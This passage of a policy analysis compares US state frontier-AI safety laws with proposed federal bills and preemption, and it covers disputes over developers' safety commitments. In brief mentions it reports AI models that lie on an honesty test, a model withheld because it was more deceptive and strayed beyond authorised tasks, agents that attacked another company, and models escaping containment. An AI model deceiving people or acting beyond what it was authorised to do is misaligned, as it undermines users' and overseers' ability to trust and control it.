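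OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI was right about the meaning, it had made the safeguards depend on an ability for which it had no reliable test.

Google's dispute was about whether it had tested the right model. It had promised new evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3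 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety tests, but it did not publish them.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean the public had used it for seven days before Google announced it. Even without that inference, the jump in the score looks like a material increase in performance.

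The clearest conflict between a developer's safety policy and its model releases was at xAI. In August 2025 it published a safety framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking model lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit. One result isn't enough to show that xAI aimed only to meet its own standard, but the outcome resembles how American carmakers met the fuel economy standard without exceeding it.

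The xAI release came before SB 53 took effect, so it carried no risk of a penalty under that law. The OpenAI and Google releases came afterwards, but neither had led to a known fine by early December 2026. ARI had warned that the law provided no systematic way to check compliance. All three accusations come from a campaigning group's reading of company documents, and no court or regulator has ruled on them. SB 53 makes the meaning of a company's promises more important, but it doesn't say who should settle an ambiguity before the model is on sale.

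### Doing more than the law required

Two decisions from autumn 2026 don't fit well with Gallagher's prediction that companies will converge on the weakest rules if they write their own.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. No state law forbids releasing such a model. OpenAI gave up the revenue the model would have earned, while competitors kept selling theirs.

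The decision has explanations other than voluntary caution. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and officials in California and Brussels were asking questions. If OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing the model, releasing it might also have broken SB 53. Customers also have reasons to avoid a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, which makes this kind of safety easier to sell than safety that protects other people. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Karnofsky's prediction that no developer would slow down significantly on its own therefore still stands.

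The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. None of the three state laws requires developers to leave specific material out of training, and Moonshot hasn't signed the EU code. Buyers gain little from a model that is worse at hacking, and it is less useful to some security researchers, so this is better evidence of over-compliance than the OpenAI case.

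Removing the material was particularly useful because Moonshot later let anyone download the model, and a company can't filter requests to copies that other people run. The benefit was modest, however. Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33 percent, so even without the removed material, the new one was much better at hacking and therefore more dangerous.

### Scores and their limits

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, graded the developers' published commitments on four subjects. Its scores give a starting point for measuring the laws' effects. The table shows the median score and the score a developer would get by adopting the industry's best commitment on every criterion.

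| Subject | Median developer | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Developers could improve a great deal just by copying each other. They could gain the most in governance, perhaps because other industries already offer models for it, while methods for analysing AI risk are still new. But a developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would still score only 54 percent overall, leaving almost half of the criteria unmet. This limits what Anthropic's promise to match its competitors could achieve.

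The comparison also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The comparison appeared before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused this decline. Anyone repeating the exercise would have to choose between grading a developer's voluntary policy and its binding one, because a developer could score well on the first and badly on the second.

It is hard to find a large American developer that published a safety framework only because a law required one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. That leaves few if any large American developers that had yet to publish one when SB 53 took effect. xAI, the most reluctant, published its full framework six months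 after the deadline it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul, but still four months before the law took effect. The French company Mistral AI has signed the EU code and is not on METR's list, so Europe may provide the first clear case of a developer publishing a framework only because a law required it.

With so few companies, it is hard to separate the laws' effects from other causes of change. The studies of child care and paper mills compared hundreds or thousands of businesses whose rules or inspectors changed at different times. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety policies, and SB 53 began to apply to all the large ones on the same day, with no similar group of American developers exempt. Some of the rules don't cover smaller and Chinese developers, but those developers also differ in money, customers and the models they sell.

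Developers also knew the laws were coming, and some may have adjusted their promises while legislators were still debating. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53 when it wrote its compliance framework. SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules for only four. In that time, models became far more capable, competition increased and OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Any of these could have led developers to change their safety policies without a new law.

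Most of the evidence also concerns what companies write rather than what they do. A better measure would be something outsiders can record for every release, such as how many days independent evaluators had with the model and whether their findings led the company to delay the launch. The Illinois audits could help collect this information from 2028, but only for testing that developers have promised to do.

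## Bills in Congress that would set a federal floor or ceiling

Congress could replace all three state frontier laws with a single federal law. Members of Congress, the White House and Anthropic have each proposed national rules since 2025, and most of the proposals would stop states from setting stricter ones. None had become law by early December 2026. The first would have removed the states' authority without creating any federal safety rule. Some later ones would give the federal government powers over AI developers that no state has.

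### A ban with no standard behind it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Such a ceiling on state rules normally comes with a federal standard, but this one did not. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

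Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. They gave up after the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also describes a \$150 million lobbying fight over states' right to regulate AI.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026.

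An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The task force has to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI safety. Illinois lawmakers passed their frontier act four months after the task force began work, so the threat of a lawsuit did not deter them. All three state laws were still on the books when AEI compared them in October.

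### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It ran to nearly 300 pages and covered frontier models, cybersecurity, job training and data centres. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the provisions on frontier models were the most important for many developers.

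The draft would have barred state laws on AI model development for three years but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A state could probably still have barred hospitals from letting a chatbot prescribe opioids, but it could not have required the chatbot's developer to test whether the model helps people make weapons. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three frontier laws.

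Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that fifty different state laws would leave the country "falling behind China", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. She added that the bill would keep Congress engaged as the technology changed. The three-year limit gives some support to that claim, because if Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers and the companies that wanted a national standard would have to ask for it again.

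LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group of Democrats seeking compromise with Republicans and another preferring sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

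### What the FRONTIER Act would trade

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would impose much stronger federal oversight on frontier developers but take away most of the states' power to add to it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes both provisions.

The bill sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. A large developer also has more than \$50 million in revenue and has spent at least \$1 billion on AI development over three years. A very large developer has more than \$5 billion in revenue and has spent at least \$10 billion over the same period. Beyond compute, the state laws consider only revenue, with a threshold of \$500 million a year. A frontier developer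 that spent \$2 billion over three years and earned \$100 million would have a large developer's duties under the federal bill but not under California's law.

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 already requires. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents within 180 days. SB 53 lets each company decide how much outside testing to promise, whereas the Under Secretary could presumably set a minimum.

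An independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer had complied. The maximum penalty would be \$1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer \$30 million, compared with \$1 million in California.

Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, which no state law requires an auditor to do. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify, for example, how much progress in drug discovery would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that companies with a strong incentive to release their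 models would make this calculation themselves.

The government could overrule them in an emergency:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
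3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Violating an order could cost up to \$10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

These powers would also protect companies from the government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration was already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The FRONTIER Act would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would involve a written finding, a deadline and a judge, whereas companies now have to guess what the White House will object to.

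In return, section 9 bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and independent verification, or incident reporting. This sets a ceiling on what states may require of developers on those subjects. States could still regulate people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal incident reports and to enforce the federal act.

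Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act sets no date for the ceiling to expire. The Under Secretary could tighten the act's minimum requirements for frameworks, but could raise and not lower the thresholds that decide which companies it covers. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the act to that company, and section 9 might stop a state from regulating it.

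The bill also calls for frameworks to include "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices, so the American minimum would probably follow the industry's consensus unless the Under Secretary chose to go beyond it. The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard, at the forefront of research.

### The Senate's talks and Anthropic's draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Thune was also negotiating an AI bill with Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to court challenge, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They were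 considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A duty of care can become stricter without an amendment, because what counts as a reasonable step changes as safety methods improve. But it leaves companies less sure of what the law requires, and it has little effect if nobody enforces it.

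In a September 16 letter to the Senate, ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups called for firmer rules, with safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and "a strong floor" that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-wrote the 2024 privacy bill, offered her own frontier AI framework.

In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic's bill requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in the article, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

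Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a dangerous model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The model would normally stay on sale until the judge decided, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a model can be off the market while the company and the government dispute it.

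The draft would preempt the three state frontier laws and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is an odd choice for Anthropic, which had warned for years that AI was advancing quickly. Hashim attributes the choice to the company's fear of the current administration and cites Zvi Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government would fail to enforce them against everyone.

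Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Proposals for a federal floor

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, backed by civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other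 states to set their own safeguards, so state authority has some Republican support too. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day and promised to release the full text later. The full text will determine how much room the bill would leave for stricter state laws.

ARI's own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, is the most detailed plan for a floor. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. Revisions could change the required methods but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. A developer that proves a stronger measure feasible could "prompt the government to strengthen" the next standard, which gives developers the familiar reason to hold back from proving it. Government examiners inside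 the companies would make it harder for developers to hide what they can do.

The blueprint would reduce duplication between federal and state rules without capping what states can require. If a federal duty covers the same conduct as a state duty and protects people at least as well, a company that meets the federal duty would also satisfy the state one. If the state duty is stricter, the company would still have to meet it. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

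### Would Illinois's audit rule survive?

From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how each proposal would affect that rule.

| Proposal | What developers must do | Who may update it | What states may still do | Illinois's audit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Nobody, as there is no standard | Mainly enforce general laws that don't single out AI | Unenforceable until 2035 |
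| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing | The president | Keep their laws unless a court strikes them down | Survives for now |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Follow federal rules for frontier models | Congress, with pressure to act before the bar on states ends | Regulate use and deployment, and development after three years | Probably suspended |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Meet federal minimums, undergo yearly audits and report incidents | Under Secretary of Commerce, within limits | Regulate use, protect minors and help enforce the act | Probably displaced |
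| Senate draft, September | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Undecided | Unclear without a text | Probably displaced |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Hire self-certified evaluators | Only Congress | Protect children and enforce some other laws | Displaced |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Follow frameworks, report incidents and accept outside checks | Not yet specified | Require more | Survives |
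| ARI's blueprint | Meet government standards and undergo government examination | Federal regulator, but never to a less protective level | Require more | Survives, but a federal examination may satisfy it |

The June draft would mostly have delayed the rule. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026 and the three years had started then, Illinois could have begun its audits at the end of 2029, about two years behind schedule.

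The FRONTIER Act's effect on Illinois's audit rule is harder to determine because the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new" state laws. Illinois's governor signed the rule before the bill's sponsors introduced it, so the rule is arguably old, but no company has to hire an auditor until 2028, so the obligation could count as new when it begins. The bill would more likely displace the rule, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's act, along with California's and New York's, among the laws that the clause is "aimed at". Even if a court spared the rule, Illinois could not strengthen it by, for example, requiring auditors to judge whether a framework is adequate.

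If the FRONTIER Act displaced Illinois's law, yearly audits would continue under the federal system, but the companies subject to them would change. A company that earned \$600 million a year but had spent only \$800 million on AI development over three years would need an auditor under Illinois's law but not under the federal bill. The federal system might also start later. ARI warns that the market for private verification will take years to develop, while the bar on state laws would apply immediately. Congress could remove much of this problem by delaying preemption until the first federal audits are complete.

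### The argument over one national standard

Supporters of a ceiling mostly warn about a patchwork of state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". So far there are three such laws, and they rarely conflict.

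The complaint would be more serious if states started deciding which models developers may release. A developer that lost its case in one state might have to withhold the model there or everywhere, and that state would then be deciding for the whole country. This is a fair reason to let only the federal government suspend models, but not a reason to stop states from requiring faster incident reports or more thorough audits.

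A better argument for the FRONTIER Act is political. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said the country needed one "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". As with the 2022 privacy bill, supporters of stricter rules would give up state authority in exchange for federal rules stronger than those most states have. The trade looks better for AI than it did for privacy, because California's frontier law is much weaker relative to the federal bill than its privacy act was relative to the 2022 bill. However, the July bill omits SB 53's provision for whistleblowers to report violations.

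The coalition's letter to the Senate warns against exchanging "strong state laws" for "weaker federal standards". That warning fits Anthropic's draft fairly well, but the FRONTIER Act would be stricter than any current state law in most respects. The better objection to the Act is that its minimum requirements might not be updated in later years. An Under Secretary who dislikes regulation could leave them unchanged, and Congress could cut off the money for updating them, as it did with fuel economy standards in the 1990s. Section 9 would then prevent states from responding. Dropping section 9 while keeping the federal powers would avoid that danger, but it would also remove the industry's main reason to support the bill.

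CSIS suggests that the modest state laws, which mirror industry practice, could be a model for a federal law that preempts them. If Congress copied only those laws and barred states from going further, states could require no more than what leading companies did voluntarily in 2025. The FRONTIER Act borrows the states' definitions, including the $10^{26}$ threshold and the figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but adds considerably more.

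### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Wilkins's *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (2026) reported within days of the election that they were preparing a series of AI bills, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described the same plans in early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on July 23, and the bill will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it.

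The change of majority improves the chances of a floor, since Democrats sponsored most of the proposals that would keep stricter state laws. But members of the Democratic caucus support very different policies. Trahan's July bill would restrict the states, Jacobs and Beyer want to leave them free, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants to pause advanced AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal laboratories and security agencies define hazard levels for AI, as the government already does for nuclear facilities.

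President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode a veto. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the president's 2025 order sought to remove state laws. A floor with strong federal powers would impose such requirements and leave state laws in place. The most likely compromise therefore includes some preemption, perhaps one that expires, as in the June draft, or one that covers only the power to stop a release.

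Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. The technology lawyer Nuala O'Connor told the magazine that both parties seemed ready to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act outline and the state laws already have largely similar provisions on both. Until Congress decides what states may add to these requirements, California, New York and Illinois can still enforce their laws and pass stricter ones.
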